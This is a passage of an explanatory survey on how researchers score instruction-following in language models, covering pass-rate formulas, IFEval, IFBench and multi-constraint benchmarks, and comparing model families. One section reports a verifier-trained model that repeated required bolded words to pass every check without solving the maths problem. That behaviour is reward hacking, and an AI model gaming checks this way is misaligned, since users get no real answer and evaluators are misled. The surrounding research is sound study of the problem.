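# Measuring instruction-following in language models, facet by facet and across model families

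## What instruction-following is and how it is scored

Instruction-following is the extent to which a large language model does what people ask of it, in the way they ask. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to produce more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do agents, which carry out errands by operating other software. A request usually combines a task ("summarise this contract") with conditions on how to do it ("in under 100 words, and ask me before you send it"). A model can do the task well and still break a condition, for example by writing an excellent summary that runs to 300 words. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model "accurate but non-compliant".

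Current agents show the same gap. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models errands across simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Stripe and other services, and scored whether they followed instructions separately from whether they completed the errand. In the paper's example, an agent must email a woman's husband about dinner and then text him to check his email. An agent that skips the text has arranged the dinner but broken an instruction. On tasks with such added instructions, 30.6% of failed attempts achieved the required outcome and failed only on the instructions. This figure partly reflects the study's design, because annotators wrote the added instructions to trip up a strong model that could complete the errand itself. But *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Goal completion no longer distinguished the strongest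 models, but Kimi K2.6 and several others still scored roughly 20 to 30 points below the leaders on following instructions.

Researchers began measuring this fairly late. Early work on training models with written instructions, such as the FLAN and T0 projects of 2021 and 2022, mostly tested whether the models could do unfamiliar tasks, as Farajidizaji and Raina recount in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026). Tests that use a program to check whether a response meets an instruction's conditions became common after Zhou, Lu and colleagues released the IFEval benchmark in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023).

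### Constraints and what checks them

An instruction is any part of the input that specifies what the model should do or how it should do it. A constraint is one checkable requirement inside an instruction. For example, "Describe this kettle in exactly three paragraphs, without the word 'cheap', in a friendly tone" contains three constraints.

A short program, called a verifier, can count the paragraphs in a response and search it for a required word. No simple program can recognise a friendly tone, so researchers usually have a second language model, called a judge, check for it. The judge works from a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for the response. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge's job as a function that takes the instruction, the response and one criterion (which the paper calls a "rubric"), and returns 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and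 0 if it does not. Verifiers take little compute and return the same result every time, but they can check only a narrow range of requirements. Judges can check far more, but they make errors.

### The two pass rates

Whichever checker is used, each verdict is 1 or 0, and there are two common ways to add the verdicts up. Suppose there are *m* responses, each to a prompt with *k* constraints, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if response *i* meets constraint *j* and 0 otherwise.

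$$\text{constraint-level pass rate}=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}$$

$$\text{task-level pass rate}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}$$

The first is the share of all individual constraints that the responses meet. The second is the share of responses that meet all of their constraints, because a product of ones and zeros is 1 only when none of them is zero. The two are identical when each prompt has only one constraint.

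Suppose the prompt is: "Tell staff the office is shut on Friday. Write exactly two sentences, include the word 'Monday' and use no commas." Three responses come back.

| Response | Two sentences | "Monday" | No commas | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We are shut on Friday. Come back on Monday. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| We are shut on Friday, so plan ahead. Come back on Monday. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| We are shut on Friday. Rest well, everyone. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

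The constraint-level pass rate is 6/9, or 67%, and the task-level pass rate is 1/3, or 33%. If each response had missed exactly one constraint, the constraint-level rate would still be 67%, but the task-level rate would be zero. If two responses had been perfect and the third had missed every constraint, both rates would be 67%. The gap between the two rates therefore depends on whether failures are concentrated in a few responses or spread over many.

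Choosing between constraint-level and task-level scoring can reverse a ranking. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested fifteen models on prompts with one to twelve constraints, all checked by program. Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of the constraints and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1%, yet Gemini satisfied 39.4% of prompts in full and Llama only 12.4%. Gemini's failures were concentrated in fewer prompts, and some of that concentration may come from the scoring. The test required answers inside special tags, which Gemini supplied less than half the time. When the tags were missing, the verifiers checked its whole output, where stray text can break several constraints at once. The task-level rate is the relevant one for someone whose software crashes when any requirement fails, while the constraint-level rate is better for finding out which requirements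 cause the trouble.

Published names for these scores are inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues' "prompt-level accuracy" is the all-or-nothing rate, which Vasileva calls "strict" satisfaction. Purpura and colleagues also report a "prompt-level" accuracy, but theirs is the share of constraints each response meets, averaged over responses. That is much closer to the constraint-level rate, though the two can differ when prompts have different numbers of constraints. If one response meets its only constraint and another meets one of three, pooling the constraints gives 2/4, or 50%, while averaging the two responses gives 67%.

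### Three reasons for one failure

A zero in the table does not show why the model failed. If a prompt asks for exactly 50 words and the model writes 58, it may be unable to keep count, it may have read the request as "about 50", or it may have been able to count and understood the request but written 58 words anyway. The last case does not imply a motive, since a habit from training could cause it. The reason for the failure matters in practice because clearer wording may fix a misreading but will not help a model that cannot count.

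Distinguishing a misreading from the other two requires evidence beyond the final answer. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) examines how models that write out their reasoning before answering handle conflicts between two instructions. It sorts failures into three kinds: the reasoning omits or misstates an instruction; the reasoning states the instructions correctly but resolves the conflict wrongly; or the reasoning reaches the correct decision but the answer doesn't follow it. The paper treats the written reasoning as evidence, not as a faithful record of what the model computed, which seems appropriate. The categories also overlap in practice. *LogicIF* (2025), a test of instructions with complicated logic, separates misinterpretation from errors such as losing track of a running value, but acknowledges that one failure can be both.

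Partial credit is an easier way to get a hint of whether a model understood an instruction it failed to follow. Vasileva's verifiers return a score between 0 and 1 as well as a pass or fail, so a 48-word response to a request for 50 words scores about 0.96 but still fails. A model with high partial scores and a low pass rate probably understood the requests but didn't carry them out exactly. The hint is weak when an ordinary answer would have been close to the target anyway.

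*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) counts an answer as following the instruction if it is of the requested kind, whether or not it is correct. By this measure, a model that names Sydney when asked for Australia's capital has followed the instruction but got the fact wrong.

### Why a test needs a control for ability

A tester can conclude that a model failed to comply only after showing that it could have complied. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) distinguish capabilities, where more is always better, from propensities, which are tendencies that can be too strong or too weak. They warn that tests mix the two up when items vary in difficulty. Readiness to comply looks like a propensity, because a model with too little ignores its user and a model with too much gives up a correct answer as soon as someone objects.

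Farajidizaji and Raina built a neat control. They gave models the same question under two instructions, an ordinary one ("choose the correct option") and a contrary one ("choose an incorrect option"), and scored only the questions that a model had answered correctly under the ordinary instruction. Their failure rate is

$$\text{failure rate}=P(\text{correct answer under the contrary instruction}\mid\text{correct answer under the ordinary one})$$

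On one set of school reading questions, the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), still gave the right answer in 95.7% of these cases. The 27-billion-parameter version did so in 4.2%. These models could answer the questions correctly, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the small one's score.

Omitting the control can raise a model's score as easily as lower it. On a set of arithmetic problems where the contrary instruction was to give twice the answer, the smallest model solved only 8.7% under ordinary instructions. It was therefore unlikely to produce the original answer under any instruction, and without the control, its wrong answers would have counted as compliance. The control is also imperfect, because it shows that the model can find the answer but not that it can double it. If the model doubles the answer incorrectly, the result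 still counts as compliance because it differs from the original answer.

Vasileva instead uses each constraint's pass rate when it stands alone as the baseline. That baseline averaged 70.7% across the fifteen models, so they failed nearly 30% of the time even with only one constraint in the prompt. Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, screens first and tests compliance only on behaviour the model has shown it can produce. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) applies that screen to formatting tasks, on the grounds that a model cannot be non-compliant with something it cannot do. As a result, models are tested on different sets of scenarios. In that paper, six of ten scenarios passed the screen for one model and eight of ten for the other. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues avoid this by writing items so easy that ability should never be the limiting factor, which works only for behaviour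 that easy items can elicit.

Instruction-following can also affect scores on tests of other abilities. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that 21.1% require a specific output format that can itself be hard to produce, so a model that reasons well may lose marks on a reasoning test for getting the format wrong. They recommend testing such side skills separately.

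### Training stages and model families

Every chatbot begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text, so it continues a prompt rather than answering it (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer by training it to imitate examples of instructions paired with good responses. Preference training rewards the responses that people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks and a program rewards it when the output passes a check, such as having the correct maths answer or the right number of paragraphs. Reasoning training produces a model that writes out intermediate thinking before its answer, and it need not be a separate technique. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, made their reasoning model by running the other three stages on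 data that included long written-out thinking. From the same base model, they also made one that answers directly and one that went straight to reinforcement learning, so researchers can compare the stages from a fixed starting point. However, the base model's later training also included some instruction data, which they added deliberately.

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a lineage of data, design and training, such as Olmo, Llama, Qwen or Claude. The training stages after the base model differ among families, as *Position* (2025) notes, so a gap between two families can rarely be attributed to a single cause. The boundaries between families are also unclear. For example, DeepSeek has trained Llama models further on output from its own reasoning model, and some comparisons treat the resulting models as a separate family.

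### How researchers divide the subject

The most obvious division is by type of constraint. Purpura and colleagues sort 21 constraints for business writing into five categories:

| Category | Number | Example | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 6 | Put the body into lists that use only dashes | Program |
| Lexical | 5 | Avoid these keywords | Program |
| Syntactic | 2 | No sentence over 25 words | Program |
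| Semantic | 5 | Keep one given tone throughout | Judge |
| Business/legal | 3 | No superlatives without a source | Judge |

A category average can hide large differences between instructions. Qwen3 8B scored 82% on formatting overall, but 99.6% on replying in JSON (a standard data format) and 34% on the dashed lists. Llama 3.3 70B scored 99% on the lists. Category boundaries are also partly a matter of convention. The cap on sentence length is "syntactic" here but would count as "length" elsewhere, so category scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

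*MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) classifies each instruction on three dimensions. The first is pattern, meaning whether the constraints are shown through worked examples, set out as a list, or written into the running text. The second is category (content, format, language or length, with thirteen subcategories). The third is difficulty, which has four levels, from one or two constraints of a single category at Level I to between four and eight constraints across all four categories at Level IV. Across 18 models, the newest from 2025, average accuracy fell from 80.82% at Level I to 36.76% at Level IV. The number and variety of constraints rise together, so the fall cannot be attributed to either alone. Pattern also seems to matter. GPT-4 Turbo scored 70.75% with examples, 59.25% with lists and 52.25% with constraints in running text, although the three groups contain different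 instructions, which may explain some of the gap.

Other researchers divide instruction-following by situation. *AdvancedIF* (2025) has 402 prompts with complex explicit requests, 736 in which instructions carry over from earlier in a conversation, and 507 that test whether the model follows the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it before the user writes. Pan and colleagues use a similar split and add a class for compositional instructions, whose parts combine in a definite structure.

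Jeong instead treats compliance as one of four dispositions of a model, alongside reactivity, sociality and resilience. Within compliance, keeping to a format and giving up an opinion under pressure were uncorrelated (r = 0.002). But this result comes from only nine small models, so a fairly strong correlation in either direction remains possible. The format scores in the pilot also ranged only from 0.87 to 0.95, which left little variation that could correlate with anything else.

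Between them, these schemes and the tests built on them yield nine facets, meaning kinds of instruction-following behaviour that researchers can test and score separately:

| Facet | Example |
|---|---|
| Format, length and wording | "Use exactly three paragraphs and never write 'very'." |
| Many constraints at once | Eight such requirements in one prompt, all of which must hold |
| Tone, content and other judged requirements | "Explain the delay without sounding defensive." |
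| Persistence through a conversation | "Answer in French from now on," still in force ten messages later |
| Consistency | "Under 50 words" and "fewer than 50 words" get the same compliance, every time |
| Setting trained habits aside | "Choose a wrong answer to this question." |
| Ranking conflicting instructions | The developer requires English and the user asks for French |
| Following a procedure | "Check the stock list before you confirm the order." |
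| Declining or giving way | Refusing a harmful request but not a harmless one; keeping a correct answer when the user objects |

Real prompts usually combine these demands. *ComplexIF* (2026) states several constraints at different turns of a conversation and scores only the final response. A model that fails may therefore have failed to retain an early instruction, or it may have retained them all but been unable to satisfy them together.

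## Format, length and wording constraints checked by a program

The standard test of format, length and wording constraints is IFEval, from Zhou and colleagues.

### How IFEval works

IFEval has 25 types of constraint in nine groups.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 6 | Exactly four bullet points |
| Keywords and letters | 4 | Use a given word three times |
| Length | 4 | At least 400 words |
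| Letter case | 3 | No capital letters |
| Content markers | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Combination | 2 | Give two different responses, separated by six asterisks |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with a given phrase |
| Language | 1 | Write the whole response in Hindi |
| Punctuation | 1 | No commas |

Each constraint type is a template with blanks, so "at most N words" can produce many constraints. Attaching several filled-in templates to a request such as "write an essay" is the simplest way to make a prompt, but some of them would conflict, such as five paragraphs and fewer than 20 words. And if a constraint always had the same wording, a model might score well only because it could handle that wording.

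Zhou and colleagues attached one to three random constraints to each request, then used a language model to find illogical combinations, which they removed. They had a model rephrase the remaining prompts, then checked and edited every prompt by hand, which left 541.

To see how scoring works, take a prompt in the same style: "Write an email thanking Priya for her party. Use no commas, and end the email with: P.S. I do like the cake". Suppose a model returns this raw text:

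```
Sure, here it is:
Dear Priya
Thank you for a lovely evening.
P.S. **I do like the cake**
```

One verifier searches the text for commas and finds one after "Sure". Another compares the end of the text with the required phrase, and the asterisks, which a chat window would display as bold type, prevent a match. Both constraints fail, so the prompt also fails under the strict verdict.

Most people would accept that email. Zhou and colleagues added a loose score for such cases, which allows three edits to the response: deleting formatting marks such as asterisks, deleting the first line, and deleting the last line. Each edit can be on or off, which gives eight versions, including the original. If $v_c(r)$ is 1 when response *r* meets constraint *c* and 0 otherwise, and $T_1,\dots,T_8$ produce the eight versions, then

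$$\text{strict}(r,c)=v_c(r)\qquad\qquad \text{loose}(r,c)=\max_{t=1,\dots,8} v_c\big(T_t(r)\big)$$

| Version of the email | No commas | Required ending |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 |
| Asterisks deleted | 0 | 1 |
| First line deleted | 1 | 0 |
| Both edits | 1 | 1 |

The other four versions lose the postscript along with the last line, so they fail on the ending. But each constraint is met in at least one version, so the response passes the loose check.

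Loose scoring also passes some responses that it shouldn't. A 104-word answer to a request for at most 100 words passes if its first line is five words long. A less obvious flaw is that each constraint can pass on a different version of the response. Suppose the prompt requires at least 100 words and no commas, and a model writes 103 words with one comma, in a five-word first line. The full text is long enough and the text without its first line has no commas, so the response gets full marks although no version meets both constraints. Zhou and colleagues noted the first problem and recommended the loose score only as a complement to the strict one.

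In 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint on 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring, and PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, did so on 43.1%. Under loose scoring, GPT-4 met 85.4% of individual constraints, so the same responses can produce scores 8.5 points apart, depending on which rate someone quotes.

### Why IFEval no longer separates leading models

By June 2026, LLM Stats' *IFEval Leaderboard* had Qwen3.5-27B in first place with 95.0%, followed by Qwen3.7 Max and Qwen3.6 Plus with 94.3% each. If those figures are shares of the 541 prompts, first and second place are about four prompts apart. With that many prompts, the margin of error on a score of 95% is roughly 1.8 points either way from sampling alone. Leaderboards also collect scores from different sources, often without recording how each was computed. LLM Reference listed a top score of 96.8% in autumn 2026, with no record of the testing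 software used.

Small models now score about as well as large ones. LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, ranked second on LLM Reference. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Instruction on IFEval* listed Qwen3.5-4B at 89.8% and the older Qwen2.5-72B, which has 18 times as many parameters, at 84.3%.

Small models may have become this good at following instructions, but developers also know which 25 types of instruction IFEval tests. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that many developers train on synthetic data aimed at this skill, and that the Nemotron-4 340B technical report describes building such data from IFEval's list of types. A score of 95% on those types doesn't show how well a model would do on other types, or on the same prompts in different words.

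Passing the verifiers doesn't show that a response is any good, because they check only the constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example from a model they trained with verifiers as the reward. The prompt was a maths problem about a flower shop's profits, and the answer had to contain five given words, run to at least 972 words and highlight at least six passages. The model wrote the five words in bold over and over, which can satisfy every verifier without addressing the maths problem.

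### IFBench and unfamiliar constraints

To find out how far the skill extends, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 58 new types of constraint and 300 prompts. They collected some of the constraints from people who use language models and wrote others themselves. They then attached one or two to each of a set of real user requests that nobody had released publicly, and annotators checked that each pairing made sense. Some constraints are ordinary, such as a word limit or a template to fill in. Others are peculiar:

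- Keep two statements for every question.
- Write every *N*th word in French.
- Use only words whose length is a prime number.
- Include ten palindromes of at least five characters.

Scores were much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B went from 74.7% to 31.3%, and OLMo 2 from 61.7% to 16.7%. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored below 50% on IFBench.

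Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, learning its particular types of constraints rather than the general skill. The drop in scores from IFEval to IFBench is weak evidence for this on its own, because the new constraints were deliberately challenging and a model that had never seen an IFEval constraint would probably do worse on them too.

The training experiments are better evidence of overfitting than the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores. When the number of IFEval constraint types used in training varied, a model's IFEval score was highest with the full set, while its IFBench score depended much less on the number. Models even learned the particular numbers in the templates. They consistently scored lower when the training and test ranges differed, such as training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing on limits of 1 to 20, than when the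 ranges matched. So models do overfit, but the gap between the two benchmarks overstates how much by an unknown amount.

IFBench also doesn't always separate compliance from ability. One prompt asks for a list of European capitals above 45 degrees latitude, sorted from north to south. A model can format the list perfectly and still fail because it doesn't know where Ljubljana belongs.

### IFBench scores in 2026

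Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organisation, added IFBench to its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026) published these results from Artificial Analysis:

| Family | Models | IFBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Grok 4.20; Grok 4.3 | 82.9%; 81.3% |
| Gemini | 3 Flash; 3.1 Flash-Lite; 3.1 Pro | 78.0%; 77.2%; 77.1% |
| GPT | GPT-5.5; GPT-5.4 | 75.9%; 73.9% |
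| Claude | Opus 4.7; Sonnet 4.6; Haiku 4.5 | 54.3% to 58.6% |

Models from the same family get similar scores, but the families do not rank in order of general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, yet Gemini scored at least 18 points higher on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that laboratories put most of their later training into coding and tool use, and that this rarely improves how well models follow intricate instructions. That may explain why a generally strong model can do badly on IFBench, though not why Grok did so much better than Claude.

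The same article reported that IFBench had not saturated, meaning that its scores still distinguished frontier models well enough to be useful. Five weeks later, on June 16, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from the index "due to saturation". IFBench has not returned. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index's November version, which combines nine other evaluations.

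Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new models and publishes the scores separately. In late November 2026, its *IFBench Benchmark* ranked Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9% each. All three were available by mid-June, so no model released after that had overtaken them, and the best score had risen by only 0.4 points since May.

It is odd for a test to saturate at 83%. The remaining prompts may be faulty or too hard for current models, or developers may have lost interest in them. An average score isn't enough to tell which. "Saturation" also describes the crowding among the leaders better than the differences between families. A few weeks earlier, the best Grok model had led the best of those three Claude models by 24 points.

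These figures are not directly comparable with those in the original paper. Artificial Analysis uses 294 prompts, runs each one five times and reports the task-level pass rate under loose scoring, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues used 300 prompts and reported some results under strict scoring.

### Which constraints are hard

Pyatkin and colleagues break down by type of constraint the scores of an earlier version of Tülu 3 8B, taken after preference training but before reinforcement learning:

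| Test | Type | Example | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Format markers | Put the title in double angle brackets | 94.2% |
| IFEval | Letter case | Use no capital letters | 82.9% |
| IFEval | Keywords | Leave out these words | 79.3% |
| IFEval | Length | Write at least *N* sentences | 68.6% |
| IFBench | Count | Include exactly *N* numbers | 45.3% |
| IFBench | Format | Nest brackets five levels deep | 35.2% |
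| IFBench | Sentences | Make each sentence exactly *N* words longer than the last | 13.3% |
| IFBench | Words | Alternate words with odd and even numbers of syllables | 7.0% |

Format constraints appear near both the top and the bottom. How much of the response a constraint governs seems to matter more than its category. A model can satisfy a title requirement with one familiar device in one place. Length is harder because it depends on the whole response. Models do worst on it among the four IFEval categories here, even though IFEval's word and sentence limits are minimums, maximums or approximations rather than exact counts. The hardest constraints apply to every word or sentence, so a model has many chances to fail. If a model got each word right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, a 50-word response would pass only 36% of the time ($0.98^{50}\approx0.36$).

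Language models process text in tokens, chunks that often span several letters, so the individual letters of a word are usually not separate items in the model's input. This probably makes rules that involve spelling backwards or counting vowels harder for a model to follow than they look to a person.

*LexInstructEval* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested wording rules more systematically, by writing each one as a procedure, a relation and a value. For the rule "the last sentence of the second paragraph must have exactly 12 words", the procedure is to find paragraph 2, find its last sentence and count the words. The relation is "equals" and the value is 12, so the verifier checks whether the count equals 12. If a rule covers several parts of the text, such as all paragraphs, every part must comply.

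The benchmark has 2,475 instructions, about half in English and half in Chinese. Its verifier agreed with human experts on 97% of 500 sampled cases. Ren and colleagues graded the instructions by difficulty and ran 31 models four times each. OpenAI's o3 came first with 70.2% under strict scoring, but scored only 49.8% on the hard instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32.3% on those, and Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored below 20%. In a closer analysis of o3 and DeepSeek-R1, Ren and colleagues found that placing a rule one level deeper in the text (for example, on a word within a sentence within a paragraph) usually lowered accuracy more than adding another shallow rule.

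They also conclude that reasoning models consistently do better than others. This is plausible, since a model that writes out its thinking can count the words in a draft before answering, and o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4.1 (34.9%), which does not reason first. But three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on output from its reasoning model R1 scored 18.9%, 22.0% and 24.2%, slightly below ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes, so writing out reasoning is not enough by itself. The paper's claim that performance depends on the language is also weakly supported. o3 scored 76.9% in Chinese and 63.5% in English, but the two sets of instructions are not translations of each other, and the English set may just be harder.

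In the broadest comparison, *When Models Can't Follow*, Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025) gave 20 short prompts to 256 models on October 14, 2025 and compared each output with an expected answer. The average pass rate was 43.7%, but it was only 12.0% on prompts that involved rearranging text. For the hardest of the 20 prompts, models had to remove the vowels and spaces from the string "ARTIFIC4AL INTE11IGENCE", reverse what remained, insert a hyphen after every third character and put the result in lower case. Only 2.7% of models got it right.

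The prompts used by Young and colleagues do not support their inference that simple text operations are harder for models than complex mathematics. The test "Prime After 10000", which 66.4% of models passed, involves no mathematics because its prompt includes the instruction to output exactly "10007". Twelve of the 20 prompts contain the expected answer, including those meant to test Base64 encoding and password generation. The paper also reports its results inconsistently. It gives two pass rates for one test (5.5% and 14.8%), and it names a test with an 80.1% pass rate as the easiest while reporting 96.1% for another.

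The study does show that models are much better at copying text than at transforming it letter by letter, which fits the results above. The copying prompts may be the better measure of compliance, because nearly every model should be able to copy five digits. That makes it hard to explain why a third of models failed to output "10007". Nearly all requests to the models went through, so technical faults probably caused few of these failures. Some models may have added a comment, or copied the quotation marks around the number in the prompt.

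### How families compare by type of constraint

Different tests put the families in different orders.

| Family | LexInstructEval, 2025 (strict) | 20 short prompts, October 2025 | IFBench, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | not tested | 79.3% | 81.3–82.9% |
| Claude | 32.7–37.0% | 56.8% | 54.3–58.6% |
| Gemini | 45.3–50.9% | 52.1% (all Google models) | 77.1–78.0% |
| OpenAI, reasoning (o-series) | 64.6–70.2% | 48.3% (all OpenAI models) | 73.9–75.9% (GPT-5.4 and 5.5) |
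| OpenAI, non-reasoning | 27.8–34.9% | included above | not listed |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 22.7–36.2% | 48.1% (all Qwen models) | not listed |

Grok leads wherever it appears. Claude is ahead of Google's and OpenAI's averages on the 20 short prompts, which are mostly copying, but behind Gemini and OpenAI's reasoning models on the two tests with intricate rules. The 20-prompt averages in the middle column are poor evidence that Claude models copy faithfully but are weak at counting and wordplay, because they include whatever models each company had on offer, old and new, with 36 from OpenAI but only 11 from Anthropic. The scores are also noisy. The free and paid versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which should be the same model, scored 85% and 75%, a difference of two prompts.

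The gap between OpenAI's two entries on LexInstructEval is larger than the gap between most families, which suggests that how a model was trained matters more than which company trained it. Pyatkin and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison. They gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 base models the same training, with verifiers as the reward and reasoning before the answer, and the two scored almost the same. Llama got 88.2% on IFEval and 54.1% on IFBench, and Qwen got 87.8% and 53.7%. Qwen differed more from their Llama-based Tülu model, probably because Tülu had already been through other training before the verifiers were used. Tülu did better on IFEval's familiar constraints, with 92.2%, but worse on IFBench's unfamiliar sentence rules, with 36.7% to Qwen's 71.1%.

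Model families may also differ in whether they sacrifice the constraint or the quality of the answer when the two conflict. For example, a summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet is unlikely to be a good summary. Pyatkin and colleagues had a judge rate how well four existing models' responses to IFBench prompts answered the underlying request, ignoring the constraint, and compared these ratings with the verifiers' results. The two agreed most for Tülu 3 70B. The relationship was most negative for Qwen2.5-72B, so it tended to meet the constraint at the expense of the answer. Such responses count towards the pass rate even if the user would have preferred a better answer.

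## Many constraints at once

A model that nearly always meets a single constraint can still fail most prompts that contain several. Suppose it meets each constraint 90% of the time, and that failing one makes it neither more nor less likely to fail another. The probability that it meets all eight constraints in a prompt is

$$0.9^8\approx0.43$$

A model that meets each constraint 95% of the time would satisfy the whole prompt 66% of the time, and at 99% per constraint it would do so 92% of the time. To fully satisfy nine out of ten such prompts, the model would have to meet each constraint 98.7% of the time.

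This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that a constraint is no harder to follow alongside others than alone. Testing those assumptions requires a benchmark that varies the number of constraints and changes as little else as possible.

### Separating number from difficulty

In most benchmarks, prompts with more constraints also differ in other ways. IFEval's three-constraint prompts contain different tasks from its one-constraint prompts, and the harder levels of MulDimIF add both more constraints and new categories of constraint.

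One solution is to keep the task fixed and vary the number of constraints. To build ManyIFEval, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (*When Instructions Multiply*, 2025) took 216 tasks from IFEval, such as writing a blog post about sleeping well, and made ten versions of each, with one to ten constraints. They drew the constraints from 15 types that can mostly coexist and used a program to avoid the remaining conflicts. A companion test, StyleMBPP, adds one to six style rules to 500 short Python problems.

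Vasileva relies on random draws instead. Her benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, has 36 types of constraint, including exact word counts, banned letters, acrostics, tables and logic puzzles. Each prompt names a topic and adds one to 12 constraints in shuffled order. The numbers in the constraints come from the same ranges however long the list is (a word target is always between 40 and 60, for example), so longer lists do not have stricter limits. A program discards contradictory combinations, such as a five-sentence acrostic in three paragraphs of at least two sentences each.

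Vasileva tested 15 models from eight families this way. As a control, she measured each constraint's difficulty by its pass rate when used alone, and found no significant difference in average difficulty between short and long lists. She also split the prompts into easy, medium and hard thirds, and success collapsed in all three.

These controls are good but incomplete. The program rejected about 32% of combinations at four constraints and 98% at 12, so the longest prompts contain an unusual selection of compatible constraints. A combination that passes may still have no good response, because the program checks only for known contradictions.

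### How fast compliance falls

Vasileva fitted a formula to the results for one to eight constraints, where *k* is the number of constraints in the prompt:

$$\text{constraint-level pass rate}(k)=72.0\%\times0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added constraint lowers the average pass rate to 92.2% of its previous value. This formula gives 40.8% for eight constraints, close to the measured 40.7%, and its predictions for nine to 12 constraints were within 0.2 points on average. The task-level pass rate fell much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with 12.

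| Model | Task-level rate, all prompts | Constraint met when alone | Each constraint met, in eights | Task-level rate first below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.2% | 98.4% | 80.2% | 7 constraints |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.6% | 78.9% | 66.3% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 90.5% | 30.2% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4% | 80.8% | 12.1% | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 65.1% | 42.7% | 2 |
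| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.4% | 62.4% | 43.0% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.6% | 56.2% | 41.2% | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.3% | 54.9% | 40.3% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 48.4% | 14.7% | 1 |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% at three constraints or fewer, so the paper's statement that reliable performance breaks down beyond five or six constraints applies only to the best two models.

The constraint-level rates of the Llama models and Grok fall little as the list grows, but these models rarely satisfy a whole prompt. This may be because they fail some types of constraint at any list length. Grok almost never met seven of the 36 types, even alone, and almost always met seven others. Adding constraints barely changes such a model's average, but a prompt fails if the model misses even one. If constraints were drawn at random, 86% of eight-constraint prompts would include at least one of the seven that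 Grok almost never meets. Its task-level rate would therefore fall sharply even if no constraint became harder to meet when combined with others.

Models fail some constraints more often when a prompt contains several. They avoided a banned word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint and 90% of the time across all prompts. For a required paragraph structure, the rate fell from 100% to 40%. Relative to its starting point, compliance with constraints on the structure of the text declined about twice as fast as compliance with constraints on particular words and letters.

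In Vasileva's data, a constraint's position in the list made almost no difference to whether models followed it. Purpura and colleagues, whose prompts have up to 20 constraints, found that most models follow the early ones better, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral 8x7B follow the late ones better. Opposite tendencies like these could cancel out in a correlation that pools all the models, so the two results may be compatible.

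### Whether failures are independent

Constraints might interfere with each other, making some pairs much harder to satisfy together than separately. Vasileva checked for this by computing a correlation, φ, for 601 pairs. It is 1 if a model always fails both constraints or neither, and 0 if failing one gives no information about the other. The average was 0.067, and just over half of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The highest values came from constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an acrostic needs a particular number of sentences, so a response with the wrong number fails both the acrostic and the sentence count (φ = 0.50).

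Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent. If so, it may seem that multiplying the average pass rate by itself should give the task-level rate, but for eight constraints this is far off:

$$0.407^8\approx0.00075$$

That is under 0.1%, whereas 5.7% of eight-constraint prompts passed, about 75 times as many.

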